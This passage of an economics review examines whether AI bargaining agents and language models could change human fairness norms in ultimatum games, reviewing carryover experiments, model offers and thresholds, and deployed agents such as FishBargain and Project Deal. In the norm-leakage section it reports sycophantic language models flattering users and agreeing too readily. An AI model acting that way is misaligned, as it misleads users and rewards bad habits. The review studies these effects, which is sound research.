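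The 150 participants first spent 15 periods in one of two markets, where proposers and responders divided 100 chips. In one market, two proposers competed for a single responder and offered 78 chips on average. In the other, two responders competed for a single proposer, and offers averaged 31. Everyone then played 15 periods of an ordinary ultimatum game, with a new randomly chosen partner each period. Before seeing each offer, responders stated the fewest chips they would accept.

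In the first of these periods, responders who were used to high offers demanded at least 49 chips, compared with 36 for those used to low offers. A chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so these thresholds correspond to about 24% and 16% of the money. Proposers saw only whether the responder accepted, not the threshold, and partners changed at random. Responders therefore had little to gain from pretending to be tough, so the gap is good evidence that what they were willing to accept had changed.

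The gap shrank slowly from its original 13 chips. It averaged about 10 chips over all 15 periods, though this estimate was only marginally significant. The article describes the decline both as a loss of about half and as a slight fall to around 10 chips. The fitted trend of 0.44 chips per period implies a loss of about 6 chips, which is closer to half.

### A new idea of fairness, or more anger about the old one

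Herz and Taubinsky describe a responder's satisfaction with a deal as

$$U=\pi-\beta\max(r\Pi-\pi,\,0)$$

Here π is the responder's own payoff, Π is the total both players receive, and *r* is the share the responder feels entitled to. The number β sets how much each unit of shortfall hurts. (The full version also includes some discomfort at getting more than one's share.) A refusal gives a satisfaction of zero, so the lowest acceptable offer is the one at which *U* reaches zero. With these chip values, it is

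$$\frac{300\beta r}{1+\beta+2\beta r}$$

The measured thresholds fit this formula in two ways. The first is that people have changed their minds about what is fair. In that case, if β stays at 0.67, the share they feel entitled to must be about 0.39 after low offers and 0.61 after high ones. The second is that everyone feels entitled to exactly half but people differ in how much they mind getting less, so β must be 0.46 after low offers and 0.94 after high ones.

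A proposer would face the same thresholds either way, so researchers cannot tell from refusals alone whether *r* changed. Only a change in *r* would alter what people call fair, so combining this experiment with the Krupka–Weber task would help to separate the two possibilities.

The experiment also had no neutral group that skipped the markets, so it is unclear whether the high offers raised thresholds, the low offers lowered them, or both. A generous AI proposer could therefore have much more or much less influence than a stingy one.

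### Watching what others get

Two further experiments, with 294 more participants, separated the effect of the offers people saw from the effect of the money they earned. In one, participants swapped roles after the markets, so people who had earned a lot by making low offers now responded to offers. In the other, everyone learned the average offer in both markets but earned money in only one. Herz and Taubinsky attribute 50–75% of the overall effect to the offers people observed and the rest to their earnings. The effect of observed offers faded and was no longer clear after about the eighth period, while the smaller effect of earnings changed little.

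This gives AI proposers a way to influence thresholds that doesn't require copying or a payoff advantage for strict responders. The effect is probably modest. Market offers averaged about 57% of the money in one market and 14% in the other, and this 43-point difference moved thresholds by about 8 points. At that rate, each 5-point increase in the average offer raises thresholds by about 1 point.

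Suppose half the proposers someone meets are Samaritan AIs that offer 50 out of 100. If human proposers offer 10, the average offer rises from 10 to 30, and thresholds rise by about 4 points. If human proposers offer 40, thresholds rise by only 1 point. Neither change would make a tolerant person insist on 50, but small increases could matter if proposers can adjust their offers in small steps.

Habituation would work against the Discriminatory AI, because tolerant people would stay used to its low offers. They might still become stricter if they saw that strict people were getting more. If so, an employer whose software tailors each pay offer would influence its workers' demands most if the offers were public. Workers who had accepted little would then have good reason to feel cheated.

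It is less clear whether people get used to a machine's offers in the same way. Herz and Taubinsky's participants knew that competition caused the high or low offers, and their thresholds still moved, so people's thresholds might also move when they know an AI is following a programmed rule. But Herz and Taubinsky point to earlier findings that competition and negotiation shape what people feel entitled to, while assigned terms do not. If an AI offers everyone 50 because its designer chose that number, the offer may look more like an assigned term.

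An enforced minimum can also affect behavior after enforcement ends. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), which Herz and Taubinsky discuss, a minimum wage kept wages higher after its removal. The experimenter's suggestion about the right wage also had an effect. A strict AI responder sets a minimum too, and a conversational one can also suggest what is fair, but people may give less weight to a bargaining opponent's idea of fairness than to an experimenter's.

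### Other evidence that thresholds move

In smaller laboratory studies, refusals also depend on the offers people have encountered or expect to encounter. In *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, 27 people played a fair and an unfair block of ultimatum games. Those who started with the fair block refused 35% of offers overall, while those who started with the unfair block refused 19%. With so few people in each group, the size of this gap is very uncertain.

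Expectations can have a similar effect without direct experience. Participants in *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making* refused more offers of 1 to 3 euros when led to expect high offers from a group than when led to expect low ones, but their responses to offers of 4 and 5 euros did not differ. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a 2026 review, describes findings that the average offer people expect sets the threshold for what they accept. An AI's reputation for generosity could therefore raise thresholds, provided people expect the same generosity from each other.

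Responders may also influence other responders. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports that people can acquire someone else's dislike of unequal splits by learning which offers that person refuses. The experiment measured refusals before and after this learning phase, with a different supposed proposer for each offer, so participants weren't just reacting to one disagreeable opponent. This provides some support for the copying channel that gives AI responders most of their influence under weak selection. It also suggests that people might copy a responder's standards without comparing earnings, whereas the models assume that they compare earnings first. The finding doesn't settle whether people would adopt an AI's standards.

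### After unfair treatment by an AI

A norm of fair offers depends on people who will pay to punish unfair offers. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025) found that people are less willing to do this after unfair treatment by an AI than after the same treatment by a person.

In their four experiments, 2,425 participants first received an unfair allocation, which they could not refuse, from either an AI or a person. They then allocated resources in an unrelated game that included a human player who had acted unfairly. They could give up resources to punish this player, or keep more and leave the player unpunished. From the second experiment onwards, punishing also rewarded a player who had acted fairly.

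| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with time instead of money in the first stage | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The effect was about the same size before and after ChatGPT became familiar. It was largest in the third experiment, where the choice to punish had real consequences and the two stages involved different resources.

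Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced blame. People blame an AI less than a person for the same unfair decision, so they have less desire to see injustice punished, and this carries over to the next wrongdoer, who is human. This seems to conflict with Niszczota and Antoniou's finding that people consider a machine's low split less appropriate than a person's. Both can be true if people think it wrong for a machine to make such a decision but do not hold the machine responsible for it.

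The term "indifference" is stronger than the comparison supports. Every participant received unfair treatment from either an AI or a person, so the experiments cannot show whether an unfair AI weakened people's response to injustice or an unfair person strengthened it. The distinction hardly matters for an organisation that replaces an unfair manager with equally unfair software, because fewer people would punish wrongdoing either way, but it matters a great deal for the claim that contact with AI erodes norms. The later experiments also combined punishing one player with rewarding another, so some participants may have lost interest in helping the fair player rather than in punishing the unfair one.

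### How weaker punishment could undo a norm

Longoni (2025) argues in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* that people need moral outrage to recognise wrongdoing and uphold social norms. In the ultimatum game, even a small loss of outrage can matter if a convention is close to collapse.

Suppose proposers normally offer 40 out of 100, and responders always accept 40 but refuse 17% of offers of 30. A proposer earns 60 by offering 40 and about 58 on average by offering 30, so the convention holds. In Zhang and colleagues' third experiment, punishment was about one-sixth less common after an unfair AI than after an unfair person. If refusals fell by the same proportion, to about 14%, offering 30 would earn slightly more than 60 on average, and proposers would have a reason to cut their offers.

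The example assumes that refusing a low offer works like punishing someone for mistreating others, but people who refuse an offer are reacting to their own treatment and may stay angrier about it. Still, habituation and the blame effect both tend to make people less likely to refuse low offers. An AI proposer that makes low offers gets people used to them, and may also provoke less of the resentment that would lead people to refuse a low offer from the next human.

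### Ten rounds with a bot

Zhang and colleagues tested only unfair AI. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) varied both how the partner behaved and whether participants were led to believe it was a human or a bot. Across two experiments, 4,171 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with this partner, which was always a program, and then ten rounds with a new human partner. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the participant's previous move.

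People who had played a supposed bot cooperated less with the next person than people who had played a supposed human. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first experiment and 0.74 times as high in the second. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time, the second ratio means cooperating about 53% of the time.

The second figure is more reliable. In the first experiment, people who had just played a bot were more likely to suspect that their new partner was a bot too. They were also paired with people from the same condition, so two people who had both faced a defector could easily provoke each other. The second experiment paired people regardless of condition, and the suspicion disappeared.

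The effect of the program's conduct also carried over, about equally whether people thought it was a bot or a human. In the second experiment, people who had faced tit for tat had 1.93 times the odds of cooperating with their new partner as people who had faced random play, and those who had faced unconditional cooperation had 1.60 times the odds. Together, the estimates imply that a bot playing tit for tat left people more cooperative at first than a supposed human playing at random (1.93 × 0.74 ≈ 1.4 times the odds), but less cooperative than a supposed human playing tit for tat.

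These benefits didn't last. The effect of an always-cooperative partner was gone by about the third round with the new person, and that of a tit-for-tat partner by about the fifth. The effect of a partner who always defected was absent at first, but it emerged by the fourth round and lasted to the end. If bargaining works the same way, an AI that treats people badly would influence them for longer than one that treats them well.

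Harrell and Traeger also measured empathy in the second experiment. People felt less empathy towards a bot before play started, and this statistically accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation. The drop may have other causes. For example, a new human partner could seem unpredictable after a bot but not after another person.

Harrell and Traeger's experiment is clearer evidence of carryover than Mutzner and colleagues' public goods experiment, where the AI label made no difference to behavior in a later prisoner's dilemma. Harrell and Traeger had far more participants, and each faced the machine alone. However, their bots could neither talk nor bargain. Someone who becomes less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma might offer less in the ultimatum game or demand more, and lower offers would affect a fairness norm differently from higher demands.

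### When people teach the machine

Trying to change a machine's standards may also lead people to change their own. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. About half of the participants learned that their responses would train an AI proposer they would meet in a later session. This group refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the other participants did, but the two groups did not differ on higher offers. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

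In a second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. They also refused unfair offers more often, so the prospect of better offers for themselves cannot be the whole reason. However, refusing $3 cost participants less than a cent on average, because they received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round.

The journal article *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments and tests whether the change in behavior persists. Participants returned for another session and learned that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still refused unfair offers more often. For the 2023 experiment, the researchers had announced a follow-up within the next few weeks, so the change may well have lasted for days or longer.

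Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. People may also have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent. Kool says in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a statement from Washington University in St. Louis, that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and that the task may just have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

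This is the longest-lasting change in thresholds that any of these experiments found, but the AI's bargaining did not cause it. People were setting the norm for the AI, and being told that it was learning from them was enough to raise their own standards, including towards human proposers. A company that told customers their responses would train its negotiating software could unintentionally have the same effect. Its software would also learn from people who were stricter than usual, and might then make better offers than it needed to.

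### Norm leakage as a hypothesis

In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine several of these findings into a broader proposal they call norm leakage. They suggest that people learn they can give an AI curt orders without having to be polite, return favours or make up for any offence, and that with enough repetition they begin to treat other people the same way. Sycophantic systems, which flatter users and agree with them too readily, would make this worse because they reward such behaviour and almost never object to it.

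An experiment by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 participants fits the proposal best. All of them worked with GPT-4, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI made more demands of it and then judged an unrelated person's work about a quarter of a standard deviation more harshly. Gu and colleagues also cite Kim and McGill, who found that AI with apparent social and emotional abilities can lead people to see other people as less human and to be more tolerant of their mistreatment.

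Norm leakage is still a rather loose account of fairness in bargaining. It mainly concerns how people talk to each other, and it does not clearly predict how offers and thresholds would change. Someone used to a compliant AI might expect people to give in as well, and so offer less and demand more. Someone treated unfairly by an AI might become less willing to punish unfairness, and so demand less. Both would count as leakage, although the first raises thresholds and the second lowers them. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified which habits carry over and in which direction.

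As a remedy, Gu and colleagues propose AI systems that stay respectful but set limits and calmly resist exploitative requests. Such systems resemble a strict AI responder. They also want the handover from AI to human to be obvious, so that people keep the two settings apart. That separation would be a drawback for an AI meant to raise offers between people, because it would stop good habits as well as bad ones from carrying over.

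### How long anyone has measured carryover

| | Experience | Change afterwards | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herz and Taubinsky | 15 periods of high or low offers, no AI | Higher thresholds after high offers | Over the next 15 periods of a session of about 75 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | One unfair allocation | Less punishment of an unfair person after an AI than after a human | In the next game |
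| Harrell and Traeger | 10 rounds with a supposed bot or human | Less cooperation with a new person after a bot | Over the next 10 rounds of a session of about 10 to 13 minutes |
| Treiman and colleagues | Responding to offers while training an AI | More refusals of unfair offers | In a later session |

Apart from Treiman and colleagues' experiments, these measurements cover minutes, or an hour at most. Gu and colleagues discuss one four-week study of chatbot use, in which heavier users reported socialising less with other people. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused this, and it did not measure bargaining.

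Short experiments could overstate carryover, because in daily life people go straight back to family, colleagues and shops where the old norms still apply. They could also understate it, because someone who negotiates through software every week gets far more exposure than ten rounds provide. The brief benefit of cooperative partners in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment suggests that short experiments overstate carryover. Once people dealt with each other again, their new partners' behavior soon seemed to matter more than how well a program had treated them.

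## How current language models bargain in tests and in use

The evolutionary models give each AI agent one permanent rule, such as refusing any offer under 50. The language models behind many newer bargaining agents have no such rule built in. What they offer and accept depends on the model, the prompt, the stakes and the opponent. In tests, several models made fair or generous offers to people but would accept very little themselves. As responders, models like these would be more likely to lower people's offers than to raise them.

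### Six models in both roles

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models play the ultimatum game for sums between $10 and $10,000. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, where "B" means billions of parameters, a measure of model size. Newer models have since replaced all six. Depending on the prompt, the model played for itself or advised a person, and the other side was a person or another AI. They asked each question 50 times, each time in a new conversation.

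On average, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the sum, Gemma 23%, DeepSeek 33%, Llama 3.3 44%, Mistral 62% and Llama 3.2 68%. Offers also differed greatly between conditions. Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 94% when it played for itself, but it told people facing an AI to offer about 3%.

The next table covers games in which a model plays for itself against a person, the case that matters most for norms among people. The amounts are out of 100, averaged over the four stakes and recalculated from the published regressions.

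| Model | Offer to a person | Minimum demanded from a person | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 18 | 1 | Self-interested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 8 | Self-interested |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 50 | 20 | Samaritan as proposer only |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 3 | Inconsistent |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 48 | Roughly Samaritan, but offers too much |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | Over 50 | Roughly Samaritan, but offers too much |

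The size of the stake affected some models' offers but not others'. Llama 3.3 offered people the full amount when the stake was $10 but only about a third when it was $10,000, while DeepSeek offered them half at every stake.

None of the six models behaved like a Discriminatory AI, but they could not have done so in this test because the prompts identified the responder only as a person or an AI. The models therefore had no way to reward people for being strict.

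The advice that models give could also affect norms. DeepSeek's advice was to offer another person about 48 but an AI only 10. Such advice encourages separate standards for people and AIs, which limit an AI responder's influence. GPT-5 mini's advice was to offer another person about 4. Such a selfish offer would probably be refused, since most participants in the 10-cent experiment refused even a tenth of the sum when they thought a person had offered it.

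### Why some models offer more than half

Araujo and Uhlig use the term "altruistic mode" for offers above half and suggest that these offers come from training models to be helpful and polite. The models' written reasons point instead to the risk of refusal. Mistral, for example, advised someone to keep $1 out of $10 and offer $9 to make acceptance as likely as possible. The revised version, *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (2026), concludes that the offers reflect this risk. Araujo and Uhlig acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer, so the cause remains uncertain.

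Such offers are far too cautious if the aim is to avoid refusals. A proposer who offers 70 keeps 30, which beats an equal split only if responders refuse equal splits more than 40% of the time, and people almost never refuse them. People who copied these models would give money away for no benefit, and responders would have no more reason to be strict than they have with a Samaritan proposer.

### Responders that seldom insist on half

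In the theory, much of AI responders' leverage comes from refusing low offers. But only the two smallest models in Araujo and Uhlig's test, Mistral and Llama 3.2, demanded about half from a person, and Mistral's demands varied widely from one answer to the next. DeepSeek would refuse an offer of 10 but accept 30, and the other three models would accept almost anything.

The two Llama models adjusted to their opponents in opposite ways. Llama 3.2's minimum was at least half against people but much lower against another AI when it played for itself. Llama 3.3's minimum against people was below 10 at every stake, but its minimum against another AI rose to about half at $10,000. A company that switched between them could therefore replace a strict responder with a tolerant one without meaning to.

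In an earlier test, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) found that Gemma-7B, an older and smaller model, offered 46% to 48% and accepted almost any positive amount. A population of people who copied Gemma-7B in both roles would be in the half-fair state of Song and colleagues' model, in which proposers make high offers but responders would also accept low ones.

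Models were less forgiving in other tests. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies found that language models reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models paid to punish unfair splits more often than people did. Their punishment rose sharply when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, and it depended less on the cost than people's did. But paying to punish someone is a different decision from rejecting an offer, so a model that readily punishes could still hardly ever reject offers.

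The minimums in Araujo and Uhlig's test are also answers to a hypothetical question, so a model whose answer is to refuse 40 might still accept it in a conversation. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that tactics such as pretending to be desperate can raise a negotiator's payoff against a language model by 20%. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal, although it had access to its own costs.

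### What tolerant AI responders do to human offers

An AI responder that accepts everything makes low offers safer for proposers. Suppose people always accept 40 out of 100 but refuse 30 one time in five. A proposer then earns 60 by offering 40 and 56 on average by offering 30. Offering 30 earns more if AI agents that accept both offers replace more than about 29% of the responders and proposers cannot tell them apart from people. Offers fell in much the same way in Winter and Zamir's sessions with tough programs.

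AI responders can therefore make a population less fair as well as more fair. The evolutionary models are mostly used to estimate how many strict agents it takes to make an unfair population fair. With many current language models, it may be more practical to ask how many tolerant agents can join a reasonably fair population before it becomes unfair.

Newer products may be somewhat stricter. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30% and 47%, without the extreme generosity or selfishness of the earlier models. Their minimums were 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a person. Gu attributes the more human-like offers to successive rounds of training. But these consumer products differ in many other ways from the mostly small models in the original experiment,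 so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

Gu also found that the minimums fell as the stakes rose. AI responders would then be least strict in the largest deals, such as salaries and supply contracts.

### Ten proposers with and without the threat of refusal

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested whether models offer more when the other side can refuse. It used the instructions and stakes of 20 to 20,000 rupees from a 2011 experiment in north-east India by Andersen and colleagues, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times per condition. The human proposers in the original experiment offered only 19% of the stake on average.

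| Model | Average offer in the ultimatum game | Offered more when the other side could refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

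Newer models have since replaced all ten. GPT-5.1 had already succeeded the three older OpenAI models on the list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded Gemini 1.5 Pro. In both families, the newest model tested offered the most.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models that did not offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game fail to understand that the responder can retaliate. Differences in the instructions could also explain the result. The ultimatum instructions include a lengthy argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator instructions recommend the minimum without that argument. A model that followed the argument could offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the rules.

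The same wording probably explains why people offered so little in the original experiment, so a model that "offers more than humans" here may still offer less than most laboratory subjects.

Every prompt also included an instruction to respond as if human. The results therefore show how models imitate human proposers, which may differ from how they bargain without this instruction. A second reminder to respond like a human raised most models' offers. Most models also offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, whereas Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth on people.

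A model's offers in one test may be a poor guide to its offers in another. The full DeepSeek-R1 offered 4% in this test, while the smaller version offered people half in Araujo and Uhlig's. The two tests used different prompts as well as different versions of the model, and a company that deploys an agent writes its own prompt. Polachek and colleagues didn't test any models as responders, so their results don't show which models would enforce a norm.

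### Reading the other side

A Discriminatory AI needs to predict what each responder will accept and then use that prediction. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models did not reliably manage the second step when negotiating deals with several terms. When told about the other side's preferences, they represented them accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. The final terms largely followed the opening offers.

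Some models do adapt to their opponents. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 2,099 language-model agents with 251 people in two economic games. GPT-5 agents adjusted how many steps ahead they reasoned to match increasingly sophisticated opponents, and outperformed people. An agent with this ability might be able to learn people's thresholds, but it could use them to find people it can pay less instead of to reward strictness.

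Bargaining style also varies between closely related models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured how much of the gain from a trade each side captured. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 73% of the gain in the deals it closed, but it closed fewer deals than the other models did in that role. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and captured only 24%. *Who Should Know What?* found that one model's behavior also changes with the information each side has. When GPT-5.1 agents had full information about each other, 17 of 30 negotiations reached a final offer at the deadline, and demands had risen in 13 of those 17. With only rough information, 5 of 30 did, and demands had risen in 2 of those 5.

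An agent like this would be hard to learn from, because people who get different answers to the same offer cannot easily tell where its threshold lies. Cimpeanu and Stewart's model suggests that a rare AI responder needs a sharp threshold to influence anyone.

### Fair people, cautious language models and aggressive algorithms

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a custom algorithm. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values for the other colours. Players took turns proposing swaps, such as four red chips for three green ones, and earned the increase in the value of their chips.

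The algorithm was a Bayesian agent that kept probability estimates of what the chips were worth to the others and updated them after each acceptance or refusal. It proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself and accepted any trade that left it better off.

| | Share of the possible gains achieved, three chip colours | Typical proposals |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | About one chip for one chip |
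| GPT-4o | 62% | Small gain or a loss for the proposer; usually accepted |
| Bayesian agents | Up to 80% across versions of the game | Asked for more chips than they gave; often refused |

GPT-4o did about as well as people by making concessions, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one. Gemini 1.5 Pro also made concessions but did worse. Both models are now old, but two newer ones the researchers tried could not reliably propose valid trades.

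The one-for-one trades that people proposed, which Qian and colleagues describe as fair, can split the gains unequally. If someone who values a blue chip at 45 cents swaps it for a green chip worth 50 cents to both sides, and the other person values blue at 95 cents, the first gains 5 cents and the second gains 45. People may have proposed one-for-one trades simply because the rule was easy to follow when nobody knew the other side's values.

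The researchers warn that both language models and Bayesian agents could erode human fairness. People who realise that language models concede easily may become more aggressive, and people who repeatedly face extractive algorithms may stop expecting fairness. The experiment did not test this, because people, language models and Bayesian agents each played only with their own kind. The warning about language models fits Winter and Zamir's results, but the one about extractive algorithms is less certain. The Bayesian agents made tough proposals but accepted any gain, and both behaviours would push offers down among people who faced them in both roles.

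### Agents already in use

Companies already use AI to bargain, but there is little independent evidence about the effects. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and other firms' software manages purchasing negotiations for buyers such as Boeing and BP. The paper's source on Pactum's agents is Pactum's own website.

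FishBargain is an agent that bargains for individual sellers on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Kong, Han and colleagues (2025), who work at Alibaba, report in *FishBargain* that thousands of sellers have tried the agent. It reads the buyer's latest offer, chooses an action such as a counteroffer or a refusal, and picks a price within set limits. A language model then writes the message, sometimes adding humour or a warning that the item may sell soon.

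In the researchers' evaluation, the full system reached a deal 69% of the time, compared with 55% for a simpler baseline. Although it was built to get the highest price, its average sale price was only about 15% of the way from the seller's minimum to the list price, compared with 5% for the baseline. By the paper's formula, a higher figure on this measure favours the seller, but the text says it favours the buyer.

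In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, without human approval of individual deals. They completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

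People hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the evolutionary models, the influence of a few role models is greatest when success is this hard to see. But people who do not notice that they could have got a better deal also have little reason to demand more next time.

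| System | Who makes offers | Who can refuse | Later dealings between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pactum for Walmart | AI for the buyer, and suppliers | Either side | No measurement reported |
| FishBargain | AI for the seller, and human buyers | Either side | Not measured |
| Project Deal | AI for both sides | Only the AI agents | Not measured; people rated the fairness of deals |

None of these reports can show carryover. A simple test would be to compare how Xianyu sellers themselves bargain before and after they use the agent, and how buyers who have dealt with it treat human sellers.

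### Fixed rules that owners choose

Deployed systems may follow firmer rules than the language models inside them. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession* describes a freight negotiator in which fixed rules compute every price and the language model only handles the wording. FishBargain limits prices in a similar way. These rules make an agent more like those in the evolutionary models, because persuasion cannot move its threshold. But the threshold comes from the owner's budget or minimum price, so it may be far from an equal division of the gains.

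It is less clear how much users can change an agent's behaviour. In *Project Deal*, asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for their own agents, and the results varied more than in negotiations between people. The employees in *Project Deal* only gave short interviews, so they probably had less control over their agents than people who wrote full prompts.

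### The duty to the principal

An agent that bargains for someone (its principal) is supposed to serve that person's interests, but a refusal that teaches proposers to be fair may work against those interests. If the agent turns down 40 out of 100 and there is no second chance, its principal loses 40. If the proposer offers the principal 50 from then on, the principal gains 10 in each later deal and recovers the loss after four deals. When the two sides never meet again, the whole benefit goes to other responders, so someone who hired an agent to sell a bicycle could reasonably object to losing a sale for their benefit.

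The conflict exists for AI proposers too. A company whose agent offers 50 when people would accept 40 gives up 10 in every deal. Araujo and Uhlig regard such generosity as a defect in agents that work for profit-maximising firms, and recommend training and prompting them to stay focused on the goal. People may not welcome an overgenerous agent either, judging by the ratings in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*.

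Commercial pressure could still produce strict responders, because a reputation for refusing low offers can be profitable. An agent known never to accept less than 60 could get 60 from proposers who have no alternative, so its owner would have no reason to settle for half. The agent would demand as much as it could make the other side pay, and people who learned from it would learn either to demand as much themselves or to give in.

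An agent's owner would have reason to insist on an equal split rather than a larger share only if it cared about both sides or gained from the norm. A union that bargains for many workers could make up for a refused offer if its other members then got better ones. A marketplace might accept fewer deals today if fairer ones kept both buyers and sellers on the site. The agents in use serve one buyer or one seller at a time, and the owner bears the loss when an agent refuses an offer.
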